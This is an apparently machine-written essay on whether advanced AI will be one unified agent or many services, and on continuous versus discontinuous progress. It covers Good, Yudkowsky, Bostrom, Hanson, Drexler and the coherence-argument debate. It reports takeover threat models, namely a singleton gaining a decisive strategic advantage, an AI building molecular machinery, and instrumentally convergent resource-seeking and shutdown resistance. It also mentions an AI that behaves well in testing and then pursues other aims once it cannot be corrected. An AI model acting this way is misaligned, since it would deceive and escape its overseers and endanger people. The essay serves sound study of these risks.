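# One unified agent or many AI products: what form advanced AI takes, and whether it arrives by steps or by jumps

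## What is being asked: one AI or many, steps or jumps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. People who expect it disagree about when it will arrive, and also about two questions that matter at least as much for planning. The first is whether it will be a single system with its own aims or general ability spread over many separate products. The second is whether the human abilities that current AI still lacks will come in steps predictable from past trends or in sudden jumps. Early writers on advanced AI mostly pictured a single machine and a sudden jump together, but either could happen without the other.

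Some disagreement also arises because writers set different standards for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a somewhat looser standard. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

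### From one request to a working agent

A model is a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds. Developers of the largest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

Suppose a travel firm runs a help page on such a model. A customer types a question, and the firm's software sends it in a request with the firm's instructions and a list of tools the model may call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the process is much the same in other products. The model developer's server arranges the material into one long text, the prompt, and adds a system message. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers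 that stand for words or pieces of words. The model uses these to produce new tokens, a few at a time, and the server turns them back into text. Engineers call this step inference. The firm's software then shows the text to the customer.

The exchange does not change the model's weights, and the server does not need to store it. Codex sends every request "stateless", meaning that the software resends the whole conversation each time, with the latest message at the end. The user experiences one continuing partner, but each reply comes from a model processing a growing text on demand. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. If a thousand customers write to the help page at once, a thousand instances answer them from the same weights.

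To turn a model into an agent, developers add a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In Codex, the model outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies to the user. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds of calls, enough to exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one inference call. So when the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Together, the model and harness make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Its weights may be the same as those behind the travel firm's help page.

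Work that lasts for hours needs protection against crashes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design for its Claude models that divides an agent into a session (a log of everything that has happened), a harness, and a sandbox where the model can run code and edit files. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. An earlier design kept everything in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Under the newer design, each part that was running at the start of a job may be gone by the end, but the log and the weights persist. To run more agents, the operator starts more harnesses. Several agents can also share a job. Anthropic has built applications in autonomous sessions of several hours,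 with one agent to plan, one to write the code and one to evaluate it.

### Four questions about form

Anyone who asks whether such a system is "monolithic" or "distributed" will get a different answer depending on what they count. Four separate questions sit inside that one:

- Is there one set of weights, or are there many?
- Is there one running process, or are there many?
- Is there one coherent goal, or are there many?
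- Is there one owner, or are there many?

The answers can vary independently. The planner, coder and evaluator are several processes that share one goal. If two rival travel firms rent the same model, one set of weights serves two conflicting goals. A company may also give one job to agents built on models from different developers, so that several sets of weights serve one goal. Even counting processes takes some care, since a job that resumes after each of three harness crashes appears as one task in its log but runs as four processes on the machines.

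The developer owns the weights, but in the Codex arrangement the software that makes the request supplies the instructions and the list of tools. Control over what an instance does is therefore divided between the developer and that software.

Goals are harder to count than models, processes or owners because observers have to infer them from behaviour. An instance takes its task from its prompt, but training also leaves tendencies that every instance of the model shares. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, separates the two when discussing alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. He uses "goal alignment" for whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and "value alignment" for whether it holds to high-level principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. Two instances with opposed tasks could still share such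 principles. People disagree about whether shared tendencies like these would ever amount to a shared goal, and inspecting the software cannot settle the question.

Three pictures of advanced AI fall in different places on these four scales.

| | Weights | Running processes | Goals | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single self-improving machine | One set, replaced by its own improved versions | One | One | One project |
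| Market of specialised services | Many sets | Many | Many, each limited to a task | Many |
| Today's general models | A small number of leading sets | Very many | Many assigned tasks, with tendencies shared among copies of a model | A few developers own the weights; many customers set the tasks |

The first row combines ideas from different writers. Its best-known source is a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, published in 1966 and quoted in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Read strictly, the passage describes a succession of machines, without specifying who owns them or what they are for. The idea of a single project comes from later writing,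 especially Eliezer Yudkowsky's "FOOM" scenario, which Sarma and colleagues summarise as one project's capabilities rapidly outpacing the rest of the world.

A service, in the second row, is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and then stops, such as translating a document or checking a contract for missing clauses. The market differs from the lone machine on all four counts, although some writers think a network of agents could reach AGI collectively without any member reaching it alone ("patchwork AGI").

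Current systems fit neither the single-machine picture nor the market picture. Copies of a model share the same weights, which is close to a single machine, but they run as separate processes, which resembles a market. Ownership partly fits each picture. People with opposite expectations can therefore each cite current systems as evidence. A defect in the weights is present in every copy at once, as it would be in a single machine, but stopping one copy leaves the others running.

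### Steps, jumps and speed

Progress is continuous when it is in line with what past trends would have predicted. A discontinuity is a jump well above the trend, and the research group AI Impacts gave it a unit of measurement: years. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) takes the last known value of some measure, the rate at which it had been improving, and the new value. If the measure rises from *x*₀ to *x*₁ over a period of *t* years, and had been rising by *r* a year, then

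discontinuity = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − *t*.

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology that had been gaining two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago and stands at 800 now. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the measure. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be meaningful.

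A discontinuity is therefore always relative to a particular measure and a particular curve fitted to the past trend, so anyone who says that AI "jumped" should specify both. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign of progress in energy per unit of cost. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876, if one expects linear or exponential growth. If one instead fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, all eleven jumps disappear.

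Whether progress comes in steps or jumps is a separate question from how fast it comes, though people often confuse the two. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by training two neural networks against each other, produced poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* counts this fast progress as continuous because each paper improved a little on the last and used somewhat more computing power. A large jump, in turn, doesn't have to start a period of rapid progress. AI Impacts estimates that the Eiffel Tower, in 1889, raised the height of the tallest structure ever built by about 10,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and that the next jump of more than ten years was the Empire State Building in 1931.

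A smooth trend can still be very fast. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold) or genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold). A training run exactly on that trend uses 64 times as much computation as one three years earlier, yet it counts as zero discontinuity. A run that came two years early would be 16 times above trend, still far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which would require a run about a million times above trend. Thresholds drawn from the history of bridges and ships may be too coarse for a field growing this fast.

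DeepMind's working assumption, which it calls approximate continuity, is that there will be no large jumps in AI capability relative to the computation, data and research effort that go in. If AI began to do much of the research, that effort could surge, and capability could then rise very fast in calendar time without violating the assumption.

Older terms make these distinctions harder to follow. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow takes decades or centuries, moderate takes months or years, and fast takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined "slow" differently. As Sarma and colleagues report his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be an upheaval by any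 historical standard. Christiano did expect years to separate very powerful AI from incredibly powerful AI, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the length of this gap doesn't determine whether progress is continuous. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that smooth takeoffs will be faster in calendar time than abrupt ones. This is plausible because AI that becomes useful along the way can speed up the remaining work.

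The word "jump" is just as ambiguous. Pachocki expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if development stays on its current path. A jump that continues the current path is probably not a discontinuity under the definition used here.

Continuity is also ambiguous in a way that connects pace to form. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines it partly by whether progress follows the trend and partly by the absence of any project that jumps far ahead of its rivals, but either condition can hold without the other. A published discovery could lift every developer above the trend in the same month, or one developer could stay on the trend while the others fell behind. The essay itself allows that a country or company might pull far ahead during continuous progress, so steady progress doesn't rule out a single dominant AI. It compares this to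 the European states that conquered much of the world with rifles that had only ever improved gradually.

### What the answers change for a forecaster

The form advanced AI takes determines what is worth testing. If general ability will sit inside one model, evaluators can examine that model, but tests of individual models could miss ability that comes from a combination of agents. Test scores already depend on both a model and its harness, so a higher score may reflect a change in either. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and engineers added resets to the harness to correct for this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, so the resets were useless.

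Extending a trend line works for forecasting AI progress as long as that progress is continuous, but it fails at a jump, when a forecast would be most valuable. Sarma and colleagues therefore want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. In particular, they want to track the share of AI research that AI systems carry out and the length of the tasks that agents can complete unaided.

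How much warning to expect depends on both pace and speed, and on whether one is inside the company developing the AI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts Bostrom's view that a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and developers time to test each stronger system, while one lasting hours would not leave time for either. But an ability exists inside a company before it reaches products, and it reaches products before it shows up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI-driven research could accelerate inside a laboratory while outsiders see little. Progress that is continuous for the staff might then look like a jump to everyone else.

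A further question is whether experience with today's systems will help with later ones. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it has come to see AI progress as continuous, which means developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In a discontinuous world, it says, they can only practise for the critical moment by treating present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. For example, an AI might behave well in testing while it is weak, then pursue other aims once nobody can correct it. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can hope to catch such deception early, with the help of older systems, and shut the AI down, but if one system leaps far ahead, its values have to be right the first time.

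*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an opinion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it any safer. It adds that OpenAI seems to use "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, while also expecting AI to change the world more than the last five centuries did. The objection is sound within limits. Continuity is a reason to think that lessons from one system will transfer to the next, but progress can be continuous and still too fast for anyone to learn those lessons before the next system arrives.

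## The case for a single unified agent

Most writers who expect advanced AI to be a single agent reached that view by reasoning, years before today's general models existed. They argued that a sufficiently capable system steers the world towards some outcome, has reason to make its goals consistent, and can improve itself. They concluded that the first project to build such a system would get so far ahead that nobody else's plans would matter much.

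The self-improvement step is the oldest. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is largely about the brain. Good thought designers would need to understand human thought better, and he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that become active together, to explain how a machine might hold memories and meanings. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. At the end of his passage on the intelligence explosion, he says the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition. The passage doesn't explain why a machine might fail to be docile, or why there would be one such machine rather than dozens. Later writers tried to explain both.

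### A system that steers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", treats intelligence as a kind of steering and defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large spaces of possibility. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any single turn, but he can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. Similarly, one can often foresee what a capable system will bring about without foreseeing how. The definition doesn't require consciousness or emotion, and even natural selection, which has no mind, satisfies it.

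A system's skill at achieving goals does not reveal which goals it has. Yudkowsky warns against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the leap from what an AI could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would also need a motive. When he later listed the argument's steps for the economist Bryan Caplan, he began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal, and went on to instrumental convergence. By that second idea, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to harm people even if it does not hate them, because it can use their atoms. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice but found the rest of the orthogonality point too full of jargon to judge.

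The current statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They too describe intelligence as predicting and steering, but they adapt the argument to neural networks. Developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody writes the goals in. Training for success on hard tasks favours systems that keep finding ways round obstacles. Such a system behaves as if it wants something, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to differ from those its developers intended. In the book's fictional scenario, a single AI runs as many copies with a common goal, so the modern argument requires one set of goals but not one running process. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a commentary from the University of Texas, concludes that the prediction of extinction is hard to judge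 with confidence because experts disagree so much.

### Why inconsistent goals cost something

A system with conflicting impulses could also steer outcomes to some extent. The argument that a capable system would instead have one coherent goal relies on the money pump, an old thought experiment from decision theory.

Suppose a trading program prefers item A to item B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one credit to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C and 10 credits. It pays a trader one credit to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has the item it started with and only 7 credits, although it preferred each item it received to the one it gave up. After six more swaps in the same order, it has C and one credit.

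No set of scores could describe these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If the program scored A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1, it would pay twice to move from C to A and then stop, with 8 credits left. An agent that keeps acting on circular preferences can therefore lose money without limit, and a consistent ranking prevents this.

Decision theorists extend the idea to risk. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. If the best outcome is worth 10, a middling one 6 and the worst 0, a coin toss between best and worst averages 5, so the agent chooses a guaranteed middling outcome over the toss. Advocates of the single-agent view argue that a system which falls short of this standard will sometimes defeat its own purposes. They argue that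 a sufficiently capable system would notice and correct itself, and that developers who want useful products would also push systems toward the standard.

The same reasoning can apply to a group. Suppose two programs share control of a building's heating. One is designed to keep the building at 18 degrees and the other at 22, and each will pay a contractor one credit to reset the dial. Every pair of changes costs them two credits and leaves the temperature where it was. Both would be better off agreeing on a setting, and if they reached such a bargain about everything, an observer could describe the pair as one agent with one goal. On this view, internal conflict wastes resources, so a strongly optimised system would have little of it.

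### Self-improvement and a lasting goal

People learn and invent better tools, but they haven't redesigned the brain that does the learning. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite its own code would be different in kind, and he compared it to the first nuclear reactor. Physicists built the reactor in Chicago in 1942, adding layers of graphite and uranium at a steady pace. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on whether each fission caused, on average, more or less than one other. Yudkowsky made the same distinction between a self-improvement that leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements and one that leads to 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, the lower rate yields about 1/400 of an improvement per round and the higher rate about 400.

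*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* points out that self-improving AI is not the same kind of process as a nuclear chain reaction. One difference is that uranium atoms are all alike, whereas the next improvement to an AI may be harder to find than the last, so the multiplier could fall below one after a promising start. The philosopher Toby Ord allows for this in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he counts cases in which the gains soon fizzle out as recursive self-improvement.

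Ord also counts a succession like Good's, in which each AI builds an entirely new one, but it is less obvious why the result should be called a single agent. The usual answer is that the goal stays the same. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. An AI would likewise judge a proposed successor by its present goal and reject one that would abandon that goal. He suggested that the AI might check its changes by formal proof, much as engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors.

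That suggestion fits hand-written code better than it fits neural networks. Nobody can currently prove what goal a large trained network will pursue, and a model asked to design its successor has no special ability to do so. An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals would face its own version of the alignment problem. It might solve the problem, or it might hesitate to build the successor. If it built the successor without solving the problem, each generation could end up with somewhat different goals.

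Self-improvement alone doesn't settle how many AIs there will be. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write of an intelligence explosion producing "intelligent systems" far more capable than humanity as a whole, a description that could fit an entire industry.

### From a head start to a singleton

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard account of how many AI projects could give way to a single agent. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination, and a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be an AI, but it could also be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. In the single-agent argument, one AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to become the singleton.

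Whether a project could gain such a lead depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is three months ahead. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom therefore thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave a single project in the lead, while one lasting decades would probably involve several projects. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either result.

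Yudkowsky calls the extreme case a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold. He cites humans as a precedent, because they started only slightly ahead of their closest relatives and took control of the planet without chimpanzees having a chance to copy the decisive innovations.

An AI would still have to turn thought into physical power. Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, so that a year of thinking takes about 31 seconds. Once it could solve the protein-folding problem, it might design simple protein machinery, have laboratories make the parts, and use them to build molecular-scale factories, all in about a week. He offered this as just one path he could think of. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting how natural proteins fold, and it is a specialised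 tool with no plans of its own. At least one ability Yudkowsky gave to a general mind therefore arrived first as something closer to a service, though this doesn't refute his scenario, which also requires designing new proteins and machines.

A leader might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not impose a world government. Bostrom answers this precedent by arguing that an AI might lack much of what restrains human leaders. People are often satisfied with moderate success, fear losing what they have, and must persuade colleagues and soldiers to cooperate. An AI with an open-ended goal and no internal factions would have fewer reasons to stop. His reply depends heavily on the earlier claim that capable systems have coherent goals.

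One can accept that superintelligence would bring a strategic advantage and still reject the idea of a single unified agent. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, but its concern is which states will hold it. It also says China could become competitive, with rivals racing through an intelligence explosion.

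Yudkowsky said he assumed very large leaps in intelligence partly as a cautious basis for planning and partly because he thought they were likely. Preparing for a lone, fast-moving AI should still help if many slow ones arrive instead, but preparation for many slow ones could fail completely against a lone fast one. This is a good reason for safety researchers to study the single-agent case, but it doesn't make that case more likely.

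### What the coherence argument leaves open

The money pump argument is the most formal part of the case, and critics have attacked it more than any other part. Much of the debate took place on the online forum LessWrong, whose *Coherence Arguments* page collects the main posts. In one of them, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that almost any behaviour can be described as maximising something.

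A robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly if its utility function gives 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. Similarly, spending nine credits was optimal for the trading program if its utility depends only on making that particular sequence of swaps, and not on the items. Coherence alone therefore doesn't show that a system will seek resources or resist being switched off. That conclusion also requires an assumption about what kinds of thing the system's utility function rewards. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the related point that trivial agents can easily satisfy the formal conditions for rationality.

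In one reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that there is pressure toward goal-directed behavior, though no guarantee of it. A system that already cares about some outcomes, and whose choices work against each other, has a reason to make those choices consistent, and it will look more goal-directed once it does. The twitching robot is possible, but a half-coherent system probably wouldn't become one.

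The other reply restricts what the system can value. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers a world where each action fully determines the next state and the system values only the state at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach either a red room or a blue room from each of two starting points, but always goes to the red room from one and the blue room from the other. If only the final room counts, no strict preference between the rooms explains both choices. The robot must either be indifferent or be failing to get what it prefers. Shah's trick no longer works because the robot places no value on the route. The theorem depends on the assumption that the system cares only about the final state, and whether training produces such systems is a factual question.

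The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none proves this claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but it does not address dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

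Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those of the trading program. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's counterexample, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. That person isn't indifferent, since the dollar would break an exact tie. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one gap cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

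An agent with gaps in its preferences might also be exploited by a money pump. If it holds the egg and a dollar, it might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it may keep the album but must refuse the egg alone. He proves that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences if it knows what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences.

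Some defenders answered that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the phrase for any result showing that an agent that avoids some self-defeating pattern must be consistent in some way. Others argued that an agent following his rule would come to look like an ordinary maximiser from outside, because its past choices fill the gaps in its ranking. Thornley replied that the coherence argument was meant to predict how agents will change their behaviour, and that such predictions require knowing what the agents have preferences about, not just finding a description that fits their behaviour afterwards.

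Thornley's logic seems right. Agents do have a reason to avoid circular preferences, but avoiding them doesn't require a single scale of value. This matters for the form of AI because a committee naturally has preferential gaps. Suppose several agents with different goals act together only on changes that none of them opposes and at least one favours. Their joint preferences are transitive but incomplete, and if they follow Thornley's rule, they can avoid being exploited while still wanting different things. The risk of exploitation therefore gives them a reason to coordinate, but not to become one agent. The two heating programs, for example, could save their credits simply by agreeing not to reopen a settled question.

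### Whether gains stay inside one project

Even an AI with perfectly coherent goals would not dominate the world if its rivals improved as fast as it did. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued this in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of the debate concerned whether the gains from AI progress would stay with one AI or spread to its rivals, though they also argued over whether that progress depends on a few large insights or many small ones.

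Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep using them in-house until it outgrows everyone else. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe this. Toolmakers normally do better by selling what they make and buying the rest from specialists, since no firm is best at everything. A company that refused to trade would have to reproduce the progress of a whole economy on its own. Hanson compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s with the explicit aim of using better tools to build better tools. The ideas were excellent, but other companies made most of the money from them.

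Yudkowsky answered that, unlike a company buying a better lathe, an AI can't easily buy a better way of thinking from a rival built on different principles, because it would be incompatible with the AI's own design. An AI's improvements to its own reasoning would therefore stay with that AI and help it make the next improvement. Hanson replied that incompatibility is common in young technologies and tends to fade as standards emerge. He expected AI projects to trade components and knowledge, because those able to use other people's parts would have an advantage over those that had to make everything themselves.

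Yudkowsky also doubted that a crowd of minds can match one very good one. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 summary of a longer paper, mentions the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a large public team that voted on its moves. The match illustrates how much a group can lose in combining its members' judgement. It is weaker evidence about an economy, where people mostly divide up the work and seldom need to vote on a single next move. The summary still lists as a question whether to expect a "local" intelligence explosion, confined to one project.

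Today's general models match Yudkowsky's expectations in some ways and Hanson's in others. Engineers usually can't take a skill out of one company's model and insert it into another's, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. But models can exchange text and code, which gives them a common format of the kind Hanson thought would emerge. Developers sell access to their models but keep the weights, so customers and even competitors can benefit from an improvement without being able to copy it. How far this lets a leading developer pull ahead depends largely on whether it sells its best model or keeps it for its own research.

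## The case for many services and agents

Hanson doubted that one AI project would pull far ahead of the others. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the more basic assumption that the AI being improved has to be an agent. In a 2019 report written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, he proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Under CAIS, people gain access to AI that can do any task at or above human level, but nobody has to build a single system that has all of these abilities and pursues its own aims. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier argument for nanotechnology as a form of precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves.

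### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler starts from how people make AI now. Researchers pick a problem, decide what range of solutions to search, write down an objective and run an optimisation method. Drexler's central argument is that advances in AI will let machines take over human tasks bit by bit, and that these tasks include the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do. He concludes that machines will take over AI research bit by bit, and that each part they take over will speed up the next advance.

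When Drexler wrote, researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs, training algorithms and training settings. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to depend on human insight for some time. He still thought narrow automation could greatly speed up research, because so much of the work is testing new ideas and combining them with old ones.

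To see how the loop works, suppose a better training method takes 100 days to develop, with the tasks done one after another, and automating a task cuts its time to almost nothing. With half of the work automated, the next method takes about 50 days. With 90% automated it takes about ten, and with 99% about one. Drexler calls the process "asymptotically" recursive because it can keep speeding up as it approaches full automation, without a particular moment when people drop out. The work that people still do could hold it back, since at 90% automation even infinitely fast software can't shorten their ten days.

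In this example, a program discovers a better training algorithm and researchers or other programs use it to build the next system, so no program rewrites itself. Ngo compares this to science, which produces better instruments that scientists then use to do better science. Yudkowsky's reactor comparison applies whether the improvements happen inside one mind or across an industry. Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen, but he considers a self-modifying agent the harder route to one, since its builders would need the same research abilities and would also have to combine them in a single system.

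He also thought people could supervise such an explosion without slowing it much. Basic research, which produces better algorithms and training methods, could run fast with little human guidance. Applications that act in the world need a lot of guidance, but developers have to provide it anyway to make something customers want, and they can do so outside the fast research loop. This separation would be hard to maintain at a company whose newest model is its main product and also helps with research on its successor.

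### Services that make services

Drexler argues that a collection of specialised services can amount to general intelligence, even if there is always some task that none of them covers, because making a new service is also a task that services can do. Suppose a shipping company wants to spot damaged containers in photographs and no existing service does this. The company describes the need to a development service, which asks what counts as damage, proposes a design, and trains and tests a system. Other services then monitor the system, collect complaints from staff and upgrade it. If development services can do this for any task, the collection can eventually do any task, although no single service can. This is what "comprehensive" means in Comprehensive AI Services. Shah, who summarised Drexler's report on LessWrong in 2019, calls the word the counterpart of "general" in AGI.

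Drexler's picture includes agents, but he said in a 2018 talk that they "are not central, they are products". The shipping company might order an agent to negotiate with ports, just as it might order a translation service. In Drexler's view, it would have no reason to order an agent that keeps redesigning itself, because development services could supply any new ability such an agent might acquire.

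Translation is Drexler's standard example of a safe but very capable service. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency pushes the system to devote its computation to translating. Drexler also finds the orthogonality thesis reassuring, though Yudkowsky used it as a warning. On that thesis, even a very intelligent system can pursue a small goal with a deadline, and such a system gains nothing from collecting resources or preventing a shutdown after the deadline.

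This argument works best for systems that don't learn or plan once they are in use. Shah pointed out that safety researchers worry mostly about systems that do, such as a trained model with a memory it can use to keep planning. Harnesses like the one in Codex now give models something close to this.

Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen malicious users and lead to addictive applications. He hoped that very capable services would come first and give responsible groups time to prepare strong defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, asked in the comments on Shah's summary where this time would come from, since somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give the pair internet access, and have an AGI almost as soon as the services existed. Shah replied that the pair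 would differ from the classic agent, because nobody had trained the combined system towards one long-term goal and people could still look at the plans. He admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem. Dai had already described a builder in a hurry who drops the requirement that people can read the plans, and Drexler's argument doesn't obviously cover this case.

### Whether the parts would stay separate

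Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he saw a dilemma after that point, because powerful services are individually hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many tasks don't divide neatly into separate parts. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that he had formed in conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding the ideas and another for writing the essay would share that impression. He accepted that an AGI might have parts, but he doubted that the best parts would have jobs people could name. If services didn't need nameable jobs, each lobe of the human brain could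 be called a service, and the combination would still be as dangerous as any other agent. He added that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably cheaper to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly.

Shah had a similar worry because, in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end (as one piece, from input to output) had recently overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them later. Drexler replied by email, in passages that Shah posted with his permission. He thought the belief that a unified agent would be more flexible or efficient came from "an illusion of simplicity", since putting all the machinery into one opaque box hides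 it without removing the need for it. This is a good reply to the claim that a unified system would be simpler, but Shah had claimed that it would perform better, which could be true even if it were just as complicated.

Shah came to think he and Drexler mainly disagreed about whether systems would remain modular and transparent. He was less sure that they disagreed about goals, because he thought it reasonable to expect even opaque, integrated systems to stay specialised for bounded tasks. AI systems could therefore become integrated and opaque without becoming the kind of agent Yudkowsky described.

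A commenter called jvmncs described how this might happen under ordinary training. Suppose a text classifier, a keyboard's spelling corrector and a translator all rely on one language-modelling service. It makes sense for each to send its errors back so that the shared service can learn from them. Shah broadly agreed and expected the main problem to be opacity, because the services would exchange information in a form that suits them but that people can't interpret. Drexler's case for transparency depends largely on inspecting what passes between services, so this kind of training would weaken it even if each service kept its own task.

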